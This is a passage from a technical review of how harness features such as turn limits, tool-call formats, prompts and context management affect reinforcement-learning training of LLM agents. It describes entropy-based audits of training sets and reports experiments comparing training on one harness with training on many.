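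None of these four studies trains a model under one policy and tests it under another. A direct test would train one copy with full histories and another with shortened ones, then run both under both policies. There is some reason to expect the training policy to affect the results. A model trained with full histories has had no need to write down important file paths, because the harness never removed them. A model trained with shortened histories might learn to take such notes, then waste effort on them when it is given full histories.

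### Training with one turn limit and testing with another

Turn limits often change between training and use, mainly because long training runs are expensive. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trains coding agents with at most 60 turns and 64,000 tokens of context, then tests them with up to 150 turns and 128,000 tokens. The shorter training limit reduces the cost of collecting several attempts per task, but the paper doesn't compare it with another training limit, so it can't show how the shorter limit affected the agents.

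A turn limit can affect what an agent learns because it changes which strategies work best. Suppose one strategy solves a task on its first attempt 40% of the time but never recovers from a mistake. Another has a 30% chance on each attempt and can try again every five turns. With a limit of five turns, the first strategy succeeds more often, 40% to 30%. With 15 turns, the second does, 66% to 40%. Training with 15 turns would reinforce the second strategy, which would then do worse than the first under a limit of five.

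In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They trained models with GRPO and varied the turn limit at test time on four benchmarks, including coding, database queries and the grid game FrozenLake. With plenty of turns, the trained models clearly beat the untrained ones, but their advantage shrank as the limit tightened, and on some tasks it reversed. The trained models showed no clear advantage even where there was still considerable room to improve, so the decline wasn't only due to tasks becoming impossible in so few turns.

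To find out what training had improved, the researchers compared the next actions of trained and untrained Qwen3-4B in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. Right after an inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. When both models continued from the same mistake, the trained one solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one. Training had made the model better at recovering from mistakes, which requires additional turns, but not at avoiding them.

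The training limit may not be the only cause. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every action, and rewarding good individual actions made performance much steadier across turn limits. So part of the problem came from rewarding only the final outcome. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, methods that assign credit to individual steps didn't help under tight limits. The researchers also tried BudgetMix, a form of domain randomization that varies the turn limit during training. It improved performance across limits and reduced the decline in the quality of single actions.

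Zhao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the search limit. They trained Qwen3-8B search agents with different limits on the number of searches, then tested them across a range of limits, keeping the tools and question sets the same. They repeated this for four versions of GRPO that assign credit differently.

| Training method | Average searches, limit of 4 | Average searches, limit of 32 | Tested with fewer than 8 searches after training with more |
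|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (rewards the final answer only) | 1.7 | about 8 | Clear drop |
| IGPO (rewards information gained at each step) | 3.0 | about 8 | Clear drop |
| GiGPO (compares actions in similar situations) | 1.6 | about 4 | Fairly stable |
| Tree-GRPO (compares branches of a run) | 2.1 | about 4 | Fairly stable |

Agents trained with the higher limit searched more, and those that searched most depended most on being able to search. More searching didn't improve the answers, though. Three of the four methods scored about 5% higher when trained and tested with a limit of four than with a limit of 32. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training over long runs.

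Raising the test limit above the training limit never added more than 0.3 points. The agents trained with a limit of four searches used fewer than four on average. Many therefore stopped before reaching the limit and had little use for a higher one. They may have learned to stop early, or they may already have had enough information. It is impossible to tell which from these questions, because nearly all of them can be answered within eight searches.

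### Stopping too soon or lacking the skill to continue

On longer tasks, extra turns can help. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with limits of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and testing it with limits of 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. The researchers credit the larger test budget with closing the gap to a leaderboard entry. An agent that always stopped by turn 50 couldn't have benefited from the extra turns. But the token limit also rose, so the improvement may have come from runs that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

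*Long-MDR* (2026) raises the turn limit in stages during training, up to 75, so that a research agent learns basic searching before it attempts long investigations. A comparison run with a limit of 75 from the start improved little at first and then got worse. That run also used a different training method, so the fixed limit may not have caused its poor results.

Agents can also stop early when they have plenty of turns left. In *AutoLab* (2026), models working under mini-swe-agent tended to submit too soon on tasks that asked them to keep making a program faster. The researchers attributed this to the harness, which was designed for submitting patches, and added a prompt telling the models to persist. The models may have learned during training that a working patch means the job is done, but the study doesn't examine this.

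How a run ends gives some evidence of why it failed. If an agent submits unfinished work with turns left, and a prompt to continue leads to a better result, it had the skill and stopped too soon. If it keeps working but repeats itself or loses track of the goal, more turns won't help, and it probably lacks the skill for long tasks. If the harness cuts it off while it is still making progress, the limit is the problem, as it partly was for SWE-agent-LM.

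None of these studies isolates the effect of the training limit on tasks that need long runs. Zhao and colleagues vary it on short tasks, and the studies of longer tasks also change the context size or the training method. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same long tasks with different turn limits and the same context size. It would then test every copy with a generous limit and record which runs the agent ended and which the harness cut off.

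## How structural variety can be measured

Developers have to notice that a feature never changes in training before they can vary it, and the usual measures of variety are little help with this. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who filter out near-duplicate environments or track how many tool categories, API combinations and types of operation a set covers. But a training set could pass all of these checks, with hundreds of different APIs, even if every call used the same syntax and every result came back in the same format.

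### Auditing a training set

An audit of the harness is a table with one row for each training environment and one column for each harness feature. A column with a single value is a constant. For the other columns, Shannon entropy measures how evenly the values are spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of environments with value *i*. Entropy is zero for a constant and one bit for an even split between two values. The effective number of values is 2 to the power *H*, which is the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy.

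Suppose that a training set has 1,000 coding tasks, each from a different repository. The model writes its tool calls as JSON in 900 of them and as tagged text in the other 100. The entropy of the call protocol is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits,

and 2^0.47 is about 1.4. The whole audit might look like this:

| Feature | Values in 1,000 environments | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
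|---|---|---|---|
| Repository (part of the task) | 1,000, one each | 9.97 | 1,000 |
| Tool-call protocol | 900 JSON, 100 tagged text | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| System prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observation format | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Context management | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the last 100 tasks used JSON too, the set would still have 1,000 tasks but only one effective harness.

It helps to count tasks and harnesses separately. In *HarnessBandit*, Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,000 tasks, each under six harnesses, which makes 12,000 combinations. That total is the amount of training material, while the variety consists of 2,000 tasks and six harnesses. Because every harness came with the same tasks, the model couldn't learn to associate one harness with easy tasks and another with hard ones.

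An audit can overstate variety if some environments contribute nothing to learning. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded attempts at coding tasks under four harnesses. When they compared rewards only among attempts at the same task under the same harness, 55.1% of the runs had an advantage of zero, because every attempt in their group had the same outcome. If this happened in all 100 of the tagged-text environments above, the model would learn about only one protocol from the reward. Auditors should therefore also calculate entropy over the runs that affect the update.

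Choosing which columns to include is harder. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) offers a detailed starting list for coding agents. Its 12 dimensions, based on the source code of 13 open-source harnesses, include the control loop, the edit format and the way the harness shortens its context. The values are hard to categorize. The number of tools ranges from 0 to 37, and 11 of the 13 harnesses combine several basic loops, such as planning before acting and repairing a patch after a failed test. Recording the number of tools as "few" or "many" gives at most one bit of entropy among these harnesses, while recording exact counts could give up to 3.7 bits, so entropy figures are only comparable between audits that use the same categories.

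Other lists divide the same kind of software differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, fits Rombaut's 12 dimensions into seven subsystems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" with seven layers, from step limits and tool schemas to permissions. None of Rombaut's dimensions covers the wording of the system prompt, the only thing that varied in CHART's training pools. An audit based on those dimensions alone would have counted all 33 of CHART's prompts as one harness.

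### A space of 243 harnesses

Bai and colleagues make the audit easier by building their harnesses from a fixed set of parts. Each of their five components has three versions:

| Component | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (S) | Direct instructions | The same rules, set in a simulated product | The same rules, told as a role-based story |
| Tool interface (T) | Original names | Related names, plus tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus tools that do nothing |
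| Observation (O) | Raw output | Output with simulated server details | Output with XML-style details |
| Context management (C) | Full history | Summary and the last five turns | Summary in a separate file and the last three turns |
| Workflow (W) | Free-form | Plan first | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 complete harnesses. The Hamming distance between two harnesses is the number of components on which they differ. Each harness has ten neighbors at distance 1, because each of its five components has two other versions. In one comparison, Bai and colleagues test the same tasks under S0 T2 O1 C1 W2 and S2 T1 O1 C2 W0. Their distance is 4 because they share only the observation format.

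Training under all 243 combinations would leave little of a fixed budget for each, so Bai and colleagues look for a smaller set in which every pair of versions from any two components appears equally often. For example, meaningless tool names must appear with raw output as often as with XML-style output.

Two components with three versions each can form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. If each pair must appear the same number of times, *λ*, the set contains 9*λ* harnesses, so its size must be a multiple of 9.

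Nine harnesses aren't enough for five components. To see why, describe each component with two contrasts, one comparing version 0 with the average of the other two and one comparing version 1 with version 2. In a set of *N* harnesses, each contrast is a list of *N* numbers, or a vector in *N* dimensions. The balance requirement makes all of these vectors perpendicular to each other and to the vector that consists only of ones. Five components give ten contrasts, so there are 11 perpendicular vectors in total, and *N* dimensions can't hold more than *N* of them. Therefore

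*N* ≥ 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11.

Statisticians call this the Rao bound. The smallest multiple of 9 that is at least 11 is 18, so the two conditions rule out any smaller set. Bai and colleagues also construct a set of 18 that works, in which each version appears six times and each pair of versions appears twice.

### Features that always vary together

Balance between components doesn't help if two features vary together inside one component. In the table above, a harness includes useless tools exactly when it replaces the original tool names with new ones. If a model does worse with new names, even a test under all 243 harnesses couldn't show whether the names or the useless tools were responsible. A model trained in this space could also learn to trust any tool with a familiar name, because no useless tool has one. The misleading names in the experiment by Lv and colleagues would fool a model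 with that habit.

Separate columns for the two features would reveal the problem. Suppose that half of the training environments have familiar names and no useless tools, while the other half have new names and useless tools. Each column has one bit of entropy, which looks like good variety. But the two columns together also have only one bit, because each determines the other. The overlap is the mutual information:

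*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the features varied independently, the mutual information would be zero and there would be four effective combinations instead of two.

Checking every pair of columns can miss a pattern that involves three. In all 18 training harnesses that Bai and colleagues list, the context version number equals the system-prompt version plus the observation version, with 3 counted as 0 and 4 as 1. For instance, prompt version 1 with observation version 1 always comes with context version 2. Any two of these components therefore determine the third, even though every pair is perfectly balanced, and only 9 of the 27 possible combinations appear.

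A model could use this pattern to predict how much history it will lose before the harness removes any. That would be an obscure thing to learn, and a model that relied on it would probably have trouble with the held-out harnesses, because 16 of the 18 break the pattern. The pattern matters more as a warning that an audit can miss a dependency if it compares components only in pairs. The entropy of the context version is 1.58 bits, and it stays the same when either the prompt or the observation format is known, but falls to zero when both are known. Balancing every combination of versions of three components would require a multiple of 27 harnesses.

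### Measuring what the agent does

Structural measures describe the features a model encountered in training, but researchers have to run the model to find out whether it depends on any of them.

The transfer gap needs the fewest runs, but it requires a harness that the model has never trained on. That is hard to guarantee for a released model whose training harnesses are unknown. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) solved this by using its own minimal harness, which no tested model could have seen. The gap also averages over tasks, so an agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks under each of two harnesses has a gap of zero, even if it solves a completely different 50 under each.

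Paired scores distinguish these cases by recording each task's result under both harnesses. The comparison also requires repeated runs under the same harness, because results vary by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task, two runs under one harness will disagree on about half of the tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) measured this variation by running every combination of model and harness three times on 107 medical tasks. Variation between repeated runs accounted for 18% of the variance in results, more than the 12% due to the harness alone. On planning tasks, where success was rare, it accounted for 40%. Consistent results across harnesses don't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, since it could be failing every task under both.

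An agent may also reach the same result in a different way. Le and colleagues classified each turn as searching, editing, testing or another type of action, then compared the shares of each type using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*JSD*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can compare the shares of turns an agent spends on each action under two harnesses. It is zero when the shares are identical and at most one bit. If an agent spends 60% of its turns searching and 40% editing under one harness, but 30% and 70% under another, the divergence is about 0.07 bits. For a single model, Le and colleagues found divergences of 0.17 to 0.35 bits between harnesses, but at most 0.0029 bits between the model before and after reinforcement learning under the same harness.

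Much of the difference between harnesses could be appropriate adaptation, because an agent with a dedicated editor should act differently from one with only a shell. The measure also doesn't account for the quality of each action. It couldn't cover Aider, one of the four training harnesses, because Aider's transcripts contain no tool calls to classify.

Wei and colleagues measure similarity between harnesses during training. Each update has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. They calculate the cosine between the gradient from one harness and running averages of the gradients from the others. A positive cosine suggests that an update under one harness also helps under another, and a negative cosine suggests that it hurts. Most of the cosines fluctuated around zero, which could mean that the model learns unrelated things under different harnesses. But gradients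 from small batches are noisy, and the published comparisons don't include two batches from the same harness, so it is unclear how high the cosine would be even then. The measure requires access to the training run, so outsiders can't use it on a released model.

### Profiles of when a harness helps

*Harness-S* uses Harness Behavior Profiles to describe what an agent does differently, which none of these numbers measures. It starts with a base harness and creates modified versions, called siblings. Each sibling's profile has a "prefer" list and an "avoid" list. Each entry gives a type of task and describes how the agent's behavior on it differs from its behavior under the base harness.

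One sibling harness, for example, warns the agent when it has three or fewer steps left. An entry in its "prefer" list covers tasks where the agent has finished its checks and must submit an answer through a dedicated tool. The agent submitted the answer under this sibling, but under the base harness it reached a conclusion and ran out of steps before submitting.

To build the profiles, the researchers freeze the model and run it under the base harness and each sibling, with the same tasks, starting states and limits. A language model then reads the paired transcripts and writes the entries. The profiles are much more informative than a score, but an entry may rest on a single pair of runs, and it describes the effect of the whole sibling, not of any single edit. The profiles also go out of date, because a reminder that helps a weak model may be useless or distracting once the model has learned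 the habit. *Harness-S* therefore rebuilds them every ten updates, and its siblings turned more failed tasks into successes with refreshed profiles than with fixed ones.

The same paired runs can be used to measure how much two harnesses overlap in the tasks they repair. If *Rᵢ* is the set of tasks that the agent fails under the base harness but solves under sibling *i*, the share of these that it also solves under sibling *j* is |*Rᵢ* ∩ *Rⱼ*| / |*Rᵢ*|. Across nine siblings, this share averaged 62%. Each sibling repaired between 11 and 15 tasks, and together they repaired 29, so even small edits to one base harness can help with different tasks. Some of the 29 may be due to chance, because nine attempts are more likely to include a success than one. In a separate comparison, *Harness-S* found that siblings together solved more tasks than the same number of attempts under the base harness.

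Bai and colleagues use a more standardized method, in which a judge model reads each transcript and scores six abilities from 1 to 5, including reading observations, tracking progress and recovering from errors. These scores are easier to compare than written profiles, but they depend on the judge, which might score the same behavior higher in a run that succeeded.

### Where the measures disagree

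Hamming distance treats every component as equally important. In Bai and colleagues' space, replacing the tool names with meaningless ones counts as a distance of 1, and so does adding server details to each result. The first change removes information that helps the model choose a tool, while the second only adds text to ignore. Equal weights can be badly misleading. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, one change of presentation barely affected the agent and another eliminated most of its success, but a distance that counts changed features would give both the same value.

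Distances based on text have a similar problem because they depend on the level of description. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) compared harnesses that an automated process had adapted to different programming languages. It used the Jaccard overlap, which is the share of items in either harness that appear in both. The overlap was 0.57 for general working habits in the harnesses developed with a DeepSeek model. It averaged 0.12 for specific details, such as build and test commands, in those developed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

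A developer could instead weight each component by how much performance drops when only that component changes. The weights would apply only to one model at one stage of training, since models differ greatly in what affects them. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8% and 92.3% across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% across the same four. The structural variety was the same for both models, so measuring it couldn't have predicted which one would be sensitive to the harness.

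Structural variety in training is an equally poor guide to what a model learns. CHART's full pool had 33 prompts, which gives about five bits of entropy if they were used equally often. But the model trained on that pool reached Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 80% parallel search with only three of those prompts.

Behavioral measures depend on which models and harnesses are sampled. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the variance in scores across harnesses by the variance across models. *MedicalHarness* calculated this ratio on its memory tasks and got 0.64 with five models but 1.45 with three of them, so the harness seemed to matter less than the model in the first case and more in the second. The choice of harnesses can also reverse the result, which is why Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a principled way to measure the distance between harnesses as an open problem.

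Structural measures also can't include a feature that nobody thought to record. Few auditors would have listed Claude Code's output limit, for example, which at first kept SERA and Nex-N1 from solving anything. The alternative versions in Bai and colleagues' space may share a less obvious feature, a common style, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, generated them all. Testing under a harness built by a different team can expose unrecorded features because it changes many of them at once. But it can't identify which one caused a drop, so researchers would still have to restore them one at a time.

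### A combined report

The table below was compiled for this report and is not an established standard. Its structural entries identify features a model could depend on, and its behavioral entries test whether it does depend on them.

| What to report | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training runs with each value of each feature, and the effective number of values | Constants and near-constants | Four open collections of coding runs used only OpenHands |
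| Effective number of complete harnesses, and any feature that others predict | Features that always vary together | Prompt and observation versions determine the context version in Bai and colleagues' 18 harnesses |
| Which tasks ran under which harnesses | A harness that comes mainly with easy or hard tasks | Wei and colleagues avoided this by using the same tasks for all six harnesses |
| Scores before and after training, under the training harness and another team's harness | Gains that don't transfer | Training on mini-swe-agent runs didn't help a model under OpenHands |
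| Tasks solved under both harnesses, one or neither, with repeated runs | Differences that averages hide, and random variation | Repeated runs explained 18% of the variance in *MedicalHarness* |
| Share of calls that the harness rejects | Unfamiliar syntax that looks like a lack of skill | OpenCode couldn't read SWE-Lego's calls |
| Rate of each important habit under every harness, including the lowest | Habits that depend on a cue | Parallel search almost disappeared when the prompt didn't ask for it |

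The structural entries take little work, because most of the information is already in configuration files and training logs. The behavioral entries take more, because testing a model before and after training under two harnesses, with three runs in each condition, requires 12 runs per task, or 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A developer without the resources for that many runs could use fewer tasks, but could then detect only larger differences. The report should also give the model checkpoint and the exact version of each harness, since further training or a product update can make the behavioral results out of date.

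## Whether training across many harnesses removes the dependence

Varying the features that usually stay fixed in training is the obvious way to reduce a model's dependence on them, but results have been mixed. CHART's pool of 33 prompts didn't produce a general search habit, and Nex-N1's scores still varied widely in tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, despite its mixed-format training data. Other experiments have gone much better, so how trainers combine harnesses may matter as much as how many they use.

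### Training on 18 harnesses instead of one

Bai and colleagues, who built the space of 243 harnesses described above, trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on general tasks that involve working with files. They trained two copies of each model for 300 steps, one only in the base harness, which uses version 0 of every component, and the other on the balanced set of 18 harnesses. They ran this comparison once with GRPO and once with PPO.

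They then tested the models under 18 held-out combinations from the same space and under Claude Code, which lies outside it. The table shows average success rates over three benchmarks, calculated from their scores.

| Model and method | Test harness | Untrained | Trained on one | Trained on 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | Held-out combinations | 19.31 | 31.06 | 40.86 |
| 4B, GRPO | Claude Code | 24.47 | 28.57 | 37.22 |
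| 4B, PPO | Held-out combinations | 19.31 | 35.09 | 38.66 |
| 4B, PPO | Claude Code | 24.47 | 32.72 | 35.19 |
| 30B, GRPO | Held-out combinations | 30.78 | 39.14 | 44.35 |
| 30B, GRPO | Claude Code | 32.03 | 35.44 | 41.20 |
| 30B, PPO | Held-out combinations | 30.78 | 36.25 | 41.15 |
| 30B, PPO | Claude Code | 32.03 | 36.38 | 42.64 |

The copies trained on 18 harnesses scored higher in every row and on each benchmark, though once by only 0.08 points. Results with GRPO were similar on OpenClaw, which is also outside the space. The average there rose from 32.02 to 36.07 for the smaller model and from 36.66 to 41.20 for the larger one.

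A higher score doesn't prove that the dependence shrank, because a better agent would score higher everywhere. For the 30B model trained with GRPO, Bai and colleagues also report scores under the base harness, which makes it possible to calculate the transfer gap. These are the results on ClawGym-Bench, the benchmark closest to the training tasks:

| Training | Base harness | Held-out combinations | Claude Code |
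|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.82 | 48.12 (gap 11.70) | 46.02 (gap 13.80) |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 (gap 1.03) | 49.62 (gap 10.01) |

The gap on held-out combinations almost disappeared, but this test is easier than it sounds because every tool name, prompt style and workflow in the held-out harnesses also appears in six of the training harnesses. Most of the gap remained under Claude Code, where these elements are new.

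Some of that remaining gap may exist only because Claude Code is harder to use. Song and colleagues trained a 30B Qwen3 model through Claude Code, which indicates how much improvement is possible there. The model gained 14.8 points on ClawGym-Bench. Bai and colleagues found gains under Claude Code of 8.5 points after training on the base harness and 12.1 after training on the 18 harnesses. The comparison is rough because the two projects may differ in training length and starting model, but it suggests that training on the 18 harnesses provided most of the improvement that direct training would have.

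The variety also lowered the score under the base harness by just 0.19 points. This small drop is surprising because the second copy did only about one eighteenth of its practice under that harness. Either practice under the other 17 harnesses was nearly as useful, or the model needs little practice to reach 60% under the base harness.

### Was it the variety or the choice of harness?

The base harness may be a poor one to train on. To check this, Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model with GRPO on three other single harnesses, chosen to differ from the base harness and from each other on at least four of the five components. They also trained it through OpenClaw.

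| Training | Held-out combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base harness | 31.06 | 28.57 |
| Alternative 1 | 35.79 | 36.11 |
| Alternative 2 | 33.52 | 33.11 |
| Alternative 3 | 35.15 | 32.72 |
| OpenClaw | not reported | 33.38 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.86 | 37.22 |

The choice of training harness matters. Under Claude Code, training on 18 harnesses beats training on the base harness alone by 8.7 points, but beats training on the best alternative single harness by only 1.1. That alternative renames the tools, adds useless ones, puts server details in the results, shortens the history aggressively and prompts the agent for a plan with regular progress checks. Training under these conditions may have helped because they are harder, or because they are closer to Claude Code, which has its own planning phase. Much of the 8.7-point gain could therefore come from replacing an unusually simple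 base harness, with variety adding little. On the held-out combinations, training on varied harnesses beats the best single harness by 5.1 points, but the training set contains all the parts used in that test.

### How many harnesses, and which ones

The researchers also changed the set of training harnesses, again with the 4B model and GRPO. The scores below for three harnesses are calculated from the reported gains.

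| Training set | ClawGym-Bench, held-out | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, held-out | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 37.33 | 38.96 | 45.60 | 40.95 |
| Three, with each component version once | 48.76 | 43.80 | 49.04 | 48.81 |
| Random 18 | 47.90 | 42.78 | 51.28 | 48.74 |
| Balanced 18 | 52.78 | 45.37 | 56.24 | 51.47 |

In three of the four columns, three harnesses gave about three quarters of the gain from the balanced 18. The random 18 did about as well as the three, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that balance helps. But a random set isn't usually very unbalanced. A component version that appears six times in a balanced set would typically appear four to eight times in a random one, although about ten of the 90 possible pairs of versions would be missing. It would be surprising if this imbalance alone lowered the score by nearly five points.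 Bai and colleagues used only one random set, so an unlucky draw or training run could account for some of the loss. The scores are averages over three rounds of testing, which doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

Training on all 243 harnesses also did worse than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 include the harnesses used for testing. The model trained on all 243 got less practice with each complete harness. With 16 tasks per step, 300 steps produce 4,800 groups of attempts, or about 267 per harness in the set of 18 and 20 in the set of 243. Both sets gave the same amount of practice with each component version, since each version appears in a third of the harnesses in either set. The full set is also perfectly balanced, so a lack of balance can't explain the worse result.

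The way harnesses were paired also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Each task ran under two harnesses on successive steps, one chosen at random and the other as close to it as possible. The closest harness always differs in two components within the balanced 18 but in only one within the full 243, so training on the full set varied the harness less on each task.

Choosing the second harness at random instead lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage of close pairs to controlled local variation. However, for 12 of the 18 harnesses, the closest partner has the same prompt, observation format and context management but a different tool interface and workflow. The advantage may instead come from changing those two components on the same task, whether or not the harnesses were close overall.

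Repetition could also explain part of the benefit, because the model saw each task twice, so the researchers ran a control that repeated each task under the same harness. On PinchBench with held-out combinations, repetition lowered the score from 54.23 to 50.34, whereas a second harness raised it to 56.24. On ClawGym-Bench, repetition helped slightly, but a second harness helped more. Using four harnesses per task was worse than using two, but because the number of steps was fixed, it also halved the number of different tasks from 2,400 to 1,200.

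Using different harnesses for different tasks, with only one harness per task, gave most of the benefit. Training this way scored 4 to 11 points higher than training on the base harness alone.

### Adding the test harness to the training set

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared training on one harness with training on several, using existing products instead of generated variants. They fine-tuned a 30B Qwen3 model on a stronger model's successful runs and then applied GRPO, with only a few hundred tasks in each stage. One version used only ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, while the other also used OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They trained both versions on the same tasks and tested them on ClawEval, a benchmark of 161 everyday tool-use tasks.

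| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training on ZeroClaw alone added 3.3 and 4.6 points under the two unseen harnesses. On 161 tasks, gains of that size are only modest evidence of transfer. Training on all three harnesses added 9.5 points under OpenClaw and 20.3 under Codex, but the model had now trained on both. These larger gains show the value of including a harness in training and leave open whether variety prepares a model for a new one. Training on ZeroClaw and OpenClaw and then testing on Codex would help answer that question.

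Training on ZeroClaw alone improved results under OpenClaw about a third as much as training that included OpenClaw, and improved results under Codex less than a quarter as much as training that included Codex. One likely reason is that an agent trained only on ZeroClaw had little need to learn to work from instruction files. ZeroClaw accepts the benchmark's tools directly, but OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept custom tools, so Yu and colleagues described the tools in separate instruction files for those two harnesses.

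Including the other harnesses didn't lower the score under ZeroClaw. Song and colleagues also found that joint training through OpenClaw and Claude Code matched or exceeded training through either one alone, but both harnesses, like ZeroClaw, were used in training.

### Mixtures that gained little

Mixing harnesses doesn't always work this well. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B for 150 steps under six harnesses, shuffled so that a typical batch contained several. On the 147 tasks of PinchBench, run under OpenClaw, one of the six, the model scored 0.331, compared with 0.330 before this training. A model trained under only OpenClaw and Codex scored 0.493.

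The average for the six-harness model combines large changes in both directions. The model evidently learned something from the mixture, since its score rose from 0.305 to 0.558 on coding and from 0.370 to 0.750 on memory tasks. But its score on writing fell from 0.483 to exactly zero. A zero across a whole category may come from one specific fault, such as never saving the text where the checker looks for it.

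Their scheduler, HarnessBandit, takes each batch from a single harness and then rates that harness on two measures. One is the average size of the advantages, which shows whether the attempts differed enough in reward to learn from. The other is the gradient cosine described earlier, which estimates whether the update also helps under the other harnesses. Harnesses with higher ratings are more likely to supply the next batch, but every harness keeps a minimum chance of being chosen.

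| Training | PinchBench under OpenClaw | ClawEval under an unseen harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 |
| OpenClaw and Codex, mixed | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Six harnesses, mixed | 0.331 | 0.510 |
| Six harnesses, scheduled | 0.506 | 0.556 |

The two-harness mixture improved performance under a familiar harness and reduced it under an unfamiliar one. A dependence on the training harnesses would produce this pattern, although the tasks also differ between the columns. The scheduled model improved on both, but the scheduler's careful selection of harnesses may not be the reason. It used each harness between 21 and 32 times, close to an even split of 25. Taking each batch from a single harness may have been enough, and Wei and colleagues don't report a run that cycled through the harnesses in order.

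Le and colleagues also found little benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B by replaying recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. The average score under those harnesses rose above that of the starting SFT model by 0.48 points when they compared rewards within each harness and by 0.77 when they compared rewards across harnesses. Neither version improved significantly under an unseen harness. The models solved only about 6% of tasks, and the training barely changed their performance even under familiar harnesses, so there was little improvement to transfer. They also didn't train a model on a single harness, so the study can't show whether mixing harnesses helped or hurt.

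### Using other harnesses when the base harness fails

*Harness-S* uses other harnesses much more selectively. Its main aim is a model that works better under one base harness, so the others serve as temporary help. Before training, a language model edits the base harness to repair particular kinds of failure, which produces 19 siblings. Training on each task then works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts under the base harness.
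2. If any attempt succeeds, all eight go into the GRPO update.
3. If all eight fail, a router selects eight siblings, and the model makes one new attempt under each.
4. The new attempts replace the failed ones in the update.

Replacing eight failures loses no learning signal, and a single success among the new attempts creates one. Because the router has to choose siblings before the new attempts run, several language models rank them for the task, using the behavior profiles described earlier, success rates on validation tasks and results on similar tasks. Higher positions earn more points, and the router selects the eight siblings with the highest totals.

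The researchers compared this method with fixed mixtures and with a control that made eight more attempts under the base harness after a complete failure. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's average success rate under the base harness on everyday apps (AppWorld), coding (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.98 | 22.50 | 64.00 |
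| Fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.69 | 23.33 | 62.78 |
| Fixed mixture with four siblings | 47.84 | 24.38 | 61.89 |
| More attempts under the base harness | 51.91 | 23.33 | 64.67 |
| *Harness-S* | 56.87 | 28.75 | 71.00 |

Both fixed mixtures stayed within 2.3 points of ordinary GRPO, while *Harness-S* gained 6 to 8 points. In the control, additional attempts accounted for only part of that gain. The rest depended on choosing a sibling harness that helped with the failed task. With randomly chosen siblings, the AppWorld score was 50.76, slightly lower than with more attempts under the base harness. Random siblings produced at least one success on 18% to 25% of the failed tasks, depending on the stage of training, compared with 46% to 67% for siblings chosen by the router.

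The siblings also took up a small part of training. The reported number of attempts implies that the method replaced 59 of 320 groups on AppWorld, and the rest came entirely from the base harness. In the mixture with Claude Code, half of the attempts at every task used Claude Code, even when the model could already solve the task without it. But creating the siblings took another 4,010 attempts before training began, so the savings are smaller than these figures suggest.

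After training, the model kept some of the benefit of the sibling harnesses even without them. In one training task, it used a sibling harness to recover a Venmo account by reading emailed codes, resetting the password and checking the login. After training, it did the same for an Amazon account under the base harness, whereas the model trained with ordinary GRPO read the inbox but left the password unchanged. Letting the router choose a harness for each AppWorld task raised success by 13.5 points before training but by only 4.6 points afterward, because the trained model needed much less help.

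The improvement also carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw. Under both, the model solved more tasks than the one trained on the fixed mixture that included Claude Code, even though *Harness-S* did not use Claude Code in training. But the model did worse under both products than under its base harness, so its performance still varied with the harness.

### Why static mixing works in some experiments and fails in others

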